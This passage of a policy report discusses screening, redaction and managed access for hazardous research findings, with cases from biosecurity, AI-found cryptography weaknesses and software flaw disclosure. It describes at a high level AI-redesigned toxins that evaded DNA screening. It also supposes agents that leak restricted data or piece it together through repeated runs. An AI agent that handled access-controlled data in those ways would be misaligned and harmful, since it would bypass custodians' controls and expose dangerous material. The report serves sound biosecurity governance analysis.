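The model was often inconsistent across the three runs. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. By convention, results are reliable from 0.80 and good enough for tentative conclusions from 0.67. GPT-4.1's alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria, so none reached the threshold for reliability. Eight reached 0.67, one of them only after rounding. The two lowest values were both for governance criteria, which no outside expert had validated.

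A paper whose average is near 3 might therefore be flagged one day and cleared the next. Consistent scores could still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake three times.

Average scores were much lower when the researchers gave the same task to GPT-OSS 120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. It averaged 0.19 on the papers that the filter had kept, while GPT-4.1 averaged 1.16. With a fixed threshold of 3, a platform's choice of model could largely determine how many papers it flagged. But part of the gap may come from how the researchers calculated the averages. One of their charts shows nearly all of GPT-4.1's scores below 1, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.16.

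As a check, the researchers also scored 500 random bioRxiv papers that the filter had discarded, which averaged 0.02, and 500 random arXiv papers, which averaged 0.001. This shows that the models rarely flag papers on unrelated subjects, which is useful to know but easy to achieve. A harder test would have mixed papers that experts had already judged hazardous with harmless papers on the same microbes. Without such a test, nobody knows what share of hazardous papers this system would catch.

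The check also reveals little about what the keyword filter missed. If one discarded paper in 10,000 were hazardous, a random sample of 500 would have only about a 5% chance of including a hazardous one. The filter could miss a paper that describes a listed microbe in unusual words, or a new organism not on any list.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They had no large-scale check by human experts, and they did not screen the methods sections, supplements and code, where the most hazardous details usually are. An abstract may sound worrying when the paper contains nothing that would help an attacker, or sound harmless when the supplement contains something that would. They plan to extend the system to full texts and compare its scores with experts' judgements. For now, they suggested that biosafety committees use such tools to decide which projects experts should review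 first, which is a sensible use for a tool that makes many mistakes.

GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and current ones may do better. There are newer results for the easier task of deciding whether a paper is relevant to a research topic. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, published in November 2026, tested seven models on three such tasks.

All seven models in that 2026 test had a balanced accuracy above 0.90, and the best reached 0.96 to 0.98. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of relevant papers that a model picks out and the share of irrelevant papers that it leaves out. The system screened 10,000 records in four minutes, a task that would take a person about 83 hours. Hazard is harder to judge than relevance, because a harmless paper and a dangerous one can be about the same virus.

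### When hazards are rare

Even a model that judged hazards this well would struggle on a large platform, because almost every post it examined would be harmless. Suppose that agents publish 100,000 posts a day, of which 10 are hazardous, and that an AI model screens every post, catching 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Those two rates give a balanced accuracy of 0.965, about the same as the best model achieved for relevance.

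On an average day the model catches 9.5 of the 10 hazardous posts. It also flags 2% of the 99,990 harmless ones, which is about 2,000 false alarms. The chance that a flagged post is really hazardous is:

hazardous posts flagged / all posts flagged = 9.5 / (9.5 + 2,000) ≈ 0.5%

There are about 210 false alarms for each hazardous post. If a person spends 15 minutes on each flagged post, the platform needs about 500 hours of review a day, or more than 60 people working full time. Fifteen minutes is optimistic for difficult cases, since the members of the NSABB spent more than 24 hours on conference calls about two papers. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms in a row may also start to approve posts without reading them properly.

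Nearly all of the workload comes from false alarms, so catching more of the hazardous posts would not reduce it. For half of the flagged posts to be hazardous, the model could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 10,500. In the example, it wrongly flags one in 50.

A cheaper solution is to add another check before human review. Suppose a slower AI model reads each flagged post in full, along with any attached data and code. It dismisses 95% of the false alarms but also 10% of the hazardous posts.

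| | One AI check | With a slower second check |
|---|---|---|
| Posts for people to review each day | About 2,010 | About 109 |
| Hazardous posts among them | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Hazardous posts missed | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Hours of human review | About 500 | About 27 |

Four people could now do the work of 60, and about one in 13 of the posts they read would be hazardous. But the platform would miss about 530 hazardous posts a year, compared with about 180 with the single check, which is almost one more a day. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the worst posts are. A platform could send posts about the most dangerous subjects straight to a person and use the slower check for everything else.

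The example also assumes that the slower model makes different mistakes from the first. If both were copies of the same model, the second might repeat most of the first one's false alarms. If it dismissed only a quarter of them and kept every hazardous post, people would still have about 1,500 posts to read, which would take nearly 380 hours.

No research platform for agents is known to handle this volume yet. Beach.Science had about 13,000 hypotheses and comments in total by mid-March. Preprint servers also receive far fewer than 100,000 papers a day. bioRxiv receives about 72, based on the Sharma dataset. At that rate, a model with a 2% false alarm rate would wrongly flag one or two papers a day, which a single reviewer could check in a morning. bioRxiv's methods work for a server of its size, but a platform that grew a thousandfold could not simply copy them.

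### A list of flagged papers is itself a hazard

Any screening system produces a list of what it considers dangerous. Sharma and colleagues said they were releasing their annotated dataset so that others could check and improve the work, and their paper names one of the preprints they flagged. Such a list could guide attackers who would otherwise have to search tens of thousands of papers, which makes it what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

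The more accurate the screening, the more damage a leaked list of flagged posts would do. In the example above, a random post has a one in 10,000 chance of being hazardous. For a post on the list from the first AI check, the chance is about one in 210, and after the slower check it is one in 13. Once human reviewers have confirmed the real cases, almost everything left on the list is hazardous. There is a fair case that secrecy would achieve little for the Sharma dataset, because its flags are so unreliable that the list would waste much of an attacker's time. The keywords also come from public government lists, the abstracts are free to download, and anyone with access to a language model could repeat the exercise cheaply.

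The reply does not apply to posts that a platform holds back before publication. Those findings may not be public anywhere, so a record that includes their full text would be more dangerous than a list of published papers.

A better argument for openness is that outsiders can't check a secret list. A biased or careless screener could block legitimate research for years without anyone noticing, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that people could misuse their tools to suppress research. But outsiders don't need the whole list to check for these problems. A platform could publish its criteria, the number of posts it flagged and how often people overruled the software, and let a few trusted experts examine a sample of cases. An author who wants to appeal needs to know only about their own paper.

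The same caution applies to Smith and Sandbrink's idea that preprint servers should warn each other about hazardous papers. If every server received every warning, each would hold a list of those papers, and the list would be only as secure as the least secure server. It would be safer for a server's screeners to ask screeners at other servers about a particular paper when they receive one that worries them.

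On open platforms, deleting a post can also reveal that someone thought it was dangerous. Anyone who keeps daily copies of a site can compare them to find deleted posts. If the host also deletes a lot of spam, the hazardous posts are harder to pick out, but they are still in the copies. A host can avoid this by screening posts before they become public, though in the example this would delay about 2,000 harmless posts a day until someone had cleared them.

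## Redacted papers with restricted access to the details

Instead of rejecting a hazardous paper or posting it in full, screeners can ask the authors to remove the dangerous details and share them only with approved people. A plan to do this with the H5N1 papers failed in 2012 because nobody would run the access system, but scientists and journals have used the approach at least twice since. In 2013 a team in California described a new botulinum toxin and kept its gene sequence secret. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a study of AI-designed toxins and gave the sensitive data to a nonprofit, which vets anyone who asks for it. The California team controlled access itself, which delayed a test showing that the toxin was less dangerous than it had seemed. The nonprofit's scheme is much better designed, but the Microsoft team spent well over a year working out what to release from a single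 study.

### A toxin without its gene sequence

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. By 2013 doctors had antitoxins for all seven known types. That October, J. R. Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth type, found in a baby with botulism, that the available antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They left the toxin's genetic sequence out of their two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* and planned to keep it secret until someone developed an effective antitoxin, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

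The journal waived its rule that authors must make such sequences public. In *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no earlier redaction in the life sciences for security reasons.

The health department at first told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld. It retracted this claim in a statement for NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), an investigation based partly on internal emails. Arnon had met officials from several agencies in May 2012, and one official told NPR that, as they understood it, the group had not recommended withholding anything. Arnon proposed the redaction, and the journal's editors agreed. The editors also consulted David Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's H5N1 paper. He called the authors' decision "responsible and prudent"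 in NPR's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2014).

One of the journal's expert reviewers disagreed. The reviewer accepted that the sequence was too risky to release at once, but thought the paper had "little value for medicine, public health or biodefense" without it. The reviewer proposed waiting a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publishing everything.

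Arnon worried that anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law, and that hackers might look for it. So his team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives.

### What the secrecy cost

The journal's editors had expected Arnon to share the details with reputable scientists, but for a long time he did not share them even with the government. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011. Officials wanted to find out whether the country's stockpiled antitoxins would work against the new toxin. In September 2012 Michael Kurilla, who directed biodefence research at an NIH office, warned Arnon by email that he was close to declaring defeat. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

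Arnon also turned down other botulinum researchers. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked repeatedly for the sequence and said Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel thought even part of the sequence would have improved diagnostic tests, which could not otherwise identify patients poisoned by the new toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, complained to the journal that without access to the materials, nobody could judge whether the toxin was new.

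Their doubts turned out to be justified. In June 2015, scientists from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported that a licensed antitoxin completely blocked the toxin, a hybrid of two known types, in mice and cells, according to CIDRAP's *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought*. Susan Maslanka, the study's first author, guessed that the California team had used an older, weaker antitoxin.

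By then, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published the sequence, in December 2014, after consulting CDC colleagues whose early results suggested that existing antitoxin worked. The sequence had stayed secret for about 14 months after the first papers. Its release went more or less as Arnon had planned, except that the treatment already existed when the sequence was withheld.

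The CDC had those early results within 11 months of receiving the strain. If Arnon had sent it by the end of 2011 and the tests had gone at the same pace, the agency would have had the results most of a year before the papers came out, and there might have been little reason to redact them. The case for secrecy depended on the claim that no antitoxin worked, and the secrecy kept other scientists from checking that claim. Arnon's caution was understandable given what he believed, but this episode is a good reason not to let the discoverer of a hazard decide alone who may examine it.

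Paul Keim, the former NSABB chair, defended the redaction in a commentary that CIDRAP summarised, arguing that the journal had warned the world about the toxin without enabling anyone to make it. Qualified laboratories eventually received the strain under federal rules for dangerous agents, but Keim objected to the delay and to withholding the sequence from everyone. He wrote that Arnon could have shared the sequence with other teams under confidential agreements, but they had to determine it again themselves. He proposed that a third party with no competing interest hold such data, or that a "sunset clause" force its eventual release.

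The California department replied that it rarely dealt with discoveries of this kind and had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat.

### Microsoft's study and three tiers of data

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that DNA synthesis companies' screening software often missed them. The companies have since updated the software. Bruce Wittmann, one of the researchers, said on a Microsoft podcast that the first fix took a week or two and the first paper about a month. The team then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what to publish. It told other synthesis companies about the problem and the fixes in July 2024, posted a cautious preprint that December, and published the full study in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

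The experts the team consulted gave contradictory advice. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, another of the study's authors, told the National Academies workshop on in silico biology that each reviewer's opinion reflected their own tolerance for risk. He said the most cautious reviewers had outsized influence because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

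If one objection is enough to redact a passage, the most worried reviewer decides the result, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If 10 reviewers judge independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless passage, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Better instructions may help. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models of proteins, told the workshop that its outside reviewers had agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks.

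*Science* rejected the first submission as too vague for anyone to reproduce, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was not surprised, because the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from replicating the work. To resolve this conflict, the team worked out a managed-access scheme with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

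Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and also an author of the study, explained how the team chose what to withhold. For each item, the authors asked what someone could do with it and whether publishing it would add to the risk, given what was already public. This allowed them to restore a lot of information that they had left out of the preprint. They sorted the rest into three tiers of increasing concern:

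1. The redesigned toxin sequences.
2. The same sequences, with a record of which ones the screening software had flagged.
3. The code that produced them.

### How IBBIS grants access

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, as Horvitz explained in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The checks are modelled on those that DNA companies make on their customers. Alexanian said the committee looks for reasons to exclude people and lets most others in. Applicants should qualify fairly easily if they have a reason to want the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. The committee gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons, which they can contest.

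Successful applicants sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. The agreement may also restrict what they can publish. A scientist who uses the restricted sequences to improve screening software might have to leave those sequences out of her paper and refer readers to IBBIS.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and review permanently. Horvitz took the idea from a long-running Stanford University study of AI, whose endowment is meant to support the study for as long as the university exists. If IBBIS can no longer run the scheme, another trusted organisation is supposed to take over.

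The restrictions end when the risks subside, which is a looser condition than Keim's sunset clause. Somebody has to decide when that has happened, and a custodian may be slow to do so because people would blame it for a disaster but would hardly notice an unnecessary delay. A fixed date for reconsidering each tier would help.

Microsoft published its accounts of the scheme at the launch, when there were no results to report. Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have since released figures on how many requests the committee has granted or refused, although an annual count would reveal nothing hazardous. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether access is as easy as Alexanian hoped, or whether the committee turns away scientists from less well-known institutions.

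### What was missing in 2012

Imperiale and Relman (2017), in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, say that managed access would need someone to decide which information to restrict, someone to hold it securely, and someone to choose who receives it, all under workable rules. American policy offered little help because, since 1985, it had recognised only open publication and national security classification as options for fundamental research.

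| | H5N1, 2012 | Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Microsoft study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted details withheld | The NSABB, at first | Arnon | The authors, after consulting officials and experts |
| Who held the details for approved users | Nobody agreed to | Arnon's team | IBBIS |
| Who chose the recipients | Nobody agreed to | Arnon | An expert committee at IBBIS |
| How the restriction ends | The journals published both papers in 2012 | FDA scientists published the sequence in 2014 | The risks subside |

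Imperiale and Relman thought that researchers should not decide alone who gets access, and that scientists, especially abroad, might not trust a government custodian. Giving the decision to IBBIS avoids relying on a government but only partly takes the decision away from the researchers. One of IBBIS's staff helped write the study and Microsoft pays for the scheme, so IBBIS is not quite the disinterested third party that Keim had in mind. It still has much less reason than a rival laboratory to refuse a request.

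The Microsoft team also had time and money, which the NSABB lacked. The team had time because the DNA companies had already updated their software, whereas health officials wanted the H5N1 results urgently. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the National Academies workshop that managed access is expensive and that independent academics and small startups cannot afford to set it up, so governments would have to help. Export controls, which obstructed the 2012 plan, could still complicate sharing sensitive details with selected foreigners.

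Horvitz wrote that, to Microsoft's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard before. However, Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the workshop that a *Science* editor had already limited a paper for security reasons, after consulting experts and federal law enforcement. That paper was about gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Later authors can copy the tiered-access process, and IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other researchers in October 2025.

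Arranging restricted access will have to be much faster than it was the first time. If agents produced just one finding a week that needed it, and each took 18 months to arrange, about 78 would be under discussion at any time. Wittmann hoped that other teams would need less time now that they have an example to follow.

### When readers can rebuild the missing part

Redaction fails if a capable reader can work out the missing details from what remains. The botulinum papers were fairly safe from this because the missing sequence was a fact about one strain of bacteria, and specialists such as Johnson and Rummel could not recover it by reading about the discovery. Other scientists learned it only after somebody with the strain determined it again.

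The Microsoft study was easier to rebuild because the researchers had used open-source tools. Once people knew the tools could do this, a skilled person could try to repeat the work. Alexanian acknowledged that publishing the sequences might only have saved such a person the setup work. Participants in the WHO's Geneva meeting had worried about the same weakness, because both H5N1 teams had used well-known methods.

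Redaction protects a measurement better than a computation. Repeating a measurement requires the sample, the equipment and usually a laboratory, whereas anyone with the idea, the tools and enough skill can redo a computation, and AI models can increasingly supply the skill. Station's agents rediscovered most of the findings in their test without seeing any results. Someone reading a redacted paper has more help than those agents had, because the reader also knows that the attempt succeeded and roughly what the answer was.

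Biological details are harder to rebuild this way. A model may fill one in with something plausible but wrong, and the user would need a laboratory to check it, which is a real barrier for now.

A redaction can also become less effective over time, even if nobody leaks the details. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv gave the National Academies workshop an example from astronomy. Researchers corrected a calculation decades later because better computers had turned a hard problem into "a trivial problem". He thought that restrictions on scientific information usually only delay its spread.

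The delay from redaction is useful if defenders can prepare a defence before someone rebuilds the missing details. When the Microsoft study appeared, DNA companies had known about the fixes for 15 months, so the redaction only needed to protect against the weaknesses that remained. The botulinum redaction lasted long enough for the CDC to test the antitoxin. Delay is worth less if a hazard has no foreseeable defence, and a redaction that readers could undo in a week would be little better than full publication.

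Details redacted from a paper may still be available in a conference talk, an early draft or somebody else's post. Workshop participants warned that obscure information becomes riskier once AI systems can find it and combine it with other sources. One suggested that reviewers consider what a new paper would make possible when combined with earlier ones. Jaime Yassif has argued that removing biological data already on the internet is unlikely to work, and that it makes more sense to manage access to data that scientists have yet to produce.

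Editors could test a redaction before relying on it. They could give the shortened paper to a few specialists and a capable AI model, under secure conditions, and ask them to reconstruct what is missing. If they succeeded quickly, removing the details would achieve little, and the editors would have to consider delaying the main claim as well. Failure would be only mildly reassuring, because a later model might succeed.

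### A spectrum of concern and duties

Most findings don't need redaction or restricted access. At the National Academies workshop, co-chair Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University described a spectrum on which the duties of people who share in silico research increase with the level of concern about it. Most such research is at the low end, where duties are light. A small portion clearly falls within the old US categories of dual use research of concern (DURC) or enhanced pandemic pathogens, and carries the heaviest duties. Research in the middle worries people but does not meet the official definitions, and London said its risks and the duties attached to it need clarifying.

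The drawing is conceptual and gives no thresholds. Participants suggested applying the idea with a short list of questions, such as whether a model could make a microbe more harmful. Most work would pass quickly, and a "yes" would lead to a deeper review. This would suit a busy agent platform, as long as something other than the author's own agent checked the answers.

A finding can also move along the spectrum. The botulinum toxin moved towards the low end once the CDC had tested it. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University warned that findings can also move the other way, because later advances can make information dangerous that seemed harmless on release.

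Because publication is irreversible, several participants thought that access should start narrow and widen as experts assess the risks. That is sensible for the few riskiest findings. As a general rule it would be harmful, because time lost to a needless restriction can't be recovered either, as the botulinum researchers found.

The workshop produced no agreed rules. Valda Vinson of *Science*, the other co-chair, admitted that journals "don't really have a good general solution" for borderline papers. She wanted risks assessed before a paper reaches a journal, with funders asking for the assessment and preprint servers paying more attention to it. But Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin-Madison said that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about publications and have "completely sidestepped this entire process".

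Sean Ekins, who runs a small drug-discovery company, told the workshop what that can lead to. For a conference talk, he and his colleagues had used their AI model to design molecules similar to known chemical weapons. They had no training in dual-use research and did not assess the risks. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," he said. Reviewers tried to limit what the team's article revealed, but it went online by mistake and stayed publicly available for a month. People later contacted Ekins hoping to use the technology to do harm, and he refused. An operator whose agents work at home has much the same lack of outside oversight, and even fewer people are likely to read a draft.

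Some participants pointed out that scientists also get little credit for holding back a dangerous result. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad suggested letting researchers formally register a risk analysis so that they could list it among their achievements. An agent platform that rewards good posts with computing time could similarly reward an agent that reports a hazard privately.

### Identity checks for agents

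IBBIS asks for an identity, an affiliation, an intended use and a signature. An AI agent cannot sensibly provide these by itself, because it has no legal identity and nobody can sue it for breaking an agreement. The obvious solution is to vet the operator and treat the agent as the operator's tool.

Companies already decide whether to give people and programs access by vetting the organisation they work for. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants describe their organisation and how it plans to use the company's models. Checking operators is also less work than checking agents, since one person may own dozens of agents, as on Moltbook.

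This works only if operators identify themselves, which EinsteinArena, for example, does not require. It may also exclude people with good intentions. The hobbyist in Ohio could try to persuade IBBIS by explaining why they have no affiliation, but a scheme that accepts only organisations would probably turn them away.

Even a thorough check of the operator reveals little about what the agent will do. A scientist can state an intended use and keep to it, but an agent that picks its own tasks may find a use its operator never considered. On a platform where every result is immediately visible, it could also post part of the restricted data before the operator notices. The operator might run many copies of the agent, each with the same data. If the agent uses a commercial AI model over the internet, the data also passes through the computers of a company that hasn't signed an access agreement.

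A usage agreement for agents would therefore have to specify which agents may handle the data and where they run, and should bar them from posting while they hold it. The custodian would also need proof that a request came from the approved operator. ClawdLab's planned digital signatures could show that an agent had used the operator's key, but not that the operator knew about the request. For the most sensitive tiers, a custodian could ask the operator to confirm each request in person.

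Withholding the data from agents entirely would be safer. National Academies workshop participants described platforms that combine tiers of access with secure computing. An agent could submit a program there, the custodian could run it on the restricted data, and the agent would receive only a summary of the results. For instance, someone developing better screening software could learn what share of the redesigned toxins the software catches without seeing any of them. The custodian would have to limit the number of runs, because an agent that could run thousands of slightly different programs might piece together the restricted data from the results.

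## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography and software, 2026

Microsoft needed an outside custodian because it wanted some scientists to see its restricted data. A company that does not want to share a hazardous finding at all can keep it on its own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2026 with weaknesses their AI models had found in the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government about the weaknesses but published no details. Anthropic published other results in full, in four papers on newer cryptography, and it reports ordinary software flaws privately to the people who can fix them. Each approach suited the results it covered. But the two companies found the withheld weaknesses separately, which suggests that others will find them too, perhaps before most organisations have replaced the affected systems.

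### The lattice papers

Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most systems in use depend on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could solve some of these problems, because it would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster. Nobody has built one yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which is meant to withstand such a machine. Two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

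On 16 November Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers results about lattices that an internal version of its Claude model had found. The cryptographers belonged to a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also shared the results with the US government. On 30 November Anthropic published all the results, including proofs that a computer can check, and the panel released its assessment the same day.

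One of the four papers describes a new quantum attack on the type of lattice that both standards use, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. The attack is not a practical threat. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, compared with about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

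The discovery matters because it implies that, if engineers scaled these systems up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would ever endanger the standards. It advised organisations to continue switching to post-quantum cryptography, to choose the highest security level they could support, and to design systems that let them quickly replace a scheme that fails.

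Anthropic had good reasons to publish. The attack could not hurt anyone yet, and many organisations were still deciding which post-quantum systems to adopt. They would much rather learn of a serious weakness in a standard before they build around it. Publishing also let outsiders examine the claims at once. A day later, Ryan (2026) explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

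The panel's two-week head start was useful because readers, unlike Fouchier's audience in Malta, received an expert assessment along with the papers. But even a short period of limited access produced rumours. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) described two weeks of speculation, including false claims on social media that a widely used older system had been broken. One cryptographer had posted that he had seen a "very significant" result.

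### The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic withheld

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers came out, three US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed a different set of findings "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three bodies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive American systems, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the companies or the affected systems. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

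Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery behind the warning was "new" and "valid", and that it concerned different algorithms from those in the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Many people had assumed that the warning was about those papers. His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

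According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* traced the warning to OpenAI and Anthropic the same day, and the companies confirmed it on 5 December. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

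The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote in a post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that his company had received a briefing and could not yet share all the details. The joint statement does not mention any review by independent cryptographers, like CIRG's review of the lattice papers.

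### What people were told to do

The advice depended on the audience. The NSA told the operators of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to find and remove several older methods, but allowed stronger versions of some established ones as a stopgap. It also advised them to build systems that can switch algorithms easily, ahead of a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a faster move for everyone.

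Whitehouse said that members of the public should not worry about their bank accounts, and that people who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get the new protection without doing anything. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Replacing cryptography takes years, so an organisation that waits for a working attack will have started too late. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. Anything recorded before an organisation switches will stay vulnerable.

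The dates give some idea of how seriously the people who know the details take the weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years' time, but now aim for the first half of 2027. The British agency kept its timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. In the United States, an executive order from June sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important government systems and 2035 for the rest. The official deadlines are not necessarily too late, because the two companies can change their systems more easily than a government can and have unusually valuable secrets to protect. A hospital or bank choosing its own deadline would benefit from knowing how much of the difference between the companies' and governments' deadlines is due to the weaknesses themselves.

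Even this limited advice gave outsiders clues about what the companies had found. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who was not in the discussions, compared the methods that the NSA wanted removed with those it still tolerated, and published a guess, still unconfirmed, about which systems were affected and what type of attack the companies had found. The details that make a warning useful to defenders also help attackers work out where to look. Officials could have hidden which systems were affected by telling everyone to replace everything equally fast, but then organisations would not have known what to replace first.

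### The reported request to pause

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios the day after the companies' statement, reported that the talks had begun in the summer. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another federal body, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It was unclear whether all three companies paused.

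Axios also reported that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He did not say which models, or whether cryptography was the reason.

Other accounts differ on how much pressure the government applied. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a shutdown of the research and proposed rules for the future, which goes well beyond a request. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency disputed the reports on 8 December. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted the same day that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow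 their work. The joint statement does not mention a pause either, though the companies used it to defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities.

A pause would stop researchers from making new findings, which goes further than withholding them. Spies would have less to steal, but the companies would also learn less about which other systems are weak, and foreign laboratories could continue their research.

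### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Software developers have a more settled procedure for dangerous discoveries. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes the details later, usually after a deadline. A typical case goes like this:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and sends a private report to the software's maintainers, the people responsible for its code.
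2. The maintainers reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a fix, known as a patch.
3. They release the patch with a short public notice telling users to install it.
4. The finder publishes the technical details once users have had time to update, or when the deadline passes.

In 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a policy of giving maintainers 90 days to release a patch before the team publishes the details of a flaw. If they meet that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainers get only seven days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes on reports from other finders, has traditionally allowed 45 days.

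The deadline gives maintainers a reason to act, since a company that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely might never pay to fix it. It also protects users from an overly cautious finder, because the finder publishes by default and needs a reason to delay. Publishing the details afterwards adds little risk, since most users are protected by then and attackers can often work out the flaw from the patch. Publication also helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

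This procedure works well when people find flaws slowly, but AI models can now find them much faster than maintainers can fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws.

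This criticism is fair if the claim is that the programme has already made software much safer, because a reported flaw is as dangerous to users as an unreported one until someone fixes it. It is a weaker criticism of the search itself. Some of the reports may have been recent, and the totals do not show how many of the flaws are serious. If attackers can use similar models, they might have found the flaws anyway.

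The backlog makes the deadline hard to enforce. To clear 4,866 flaws in 90 days, maintainers would have to fix 54 a day. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who also have to handle reports from other finders. If Anthropic published every flaw still open on day 90, it could give attackers thousands of usable leads. If it extended every deadline, maintainers would lose their main incentive to hurry. If it reported flaws more slowly, unreported flaws would accumulate on its computers, where no maintainer could work on them and a thief would find them all in one place.

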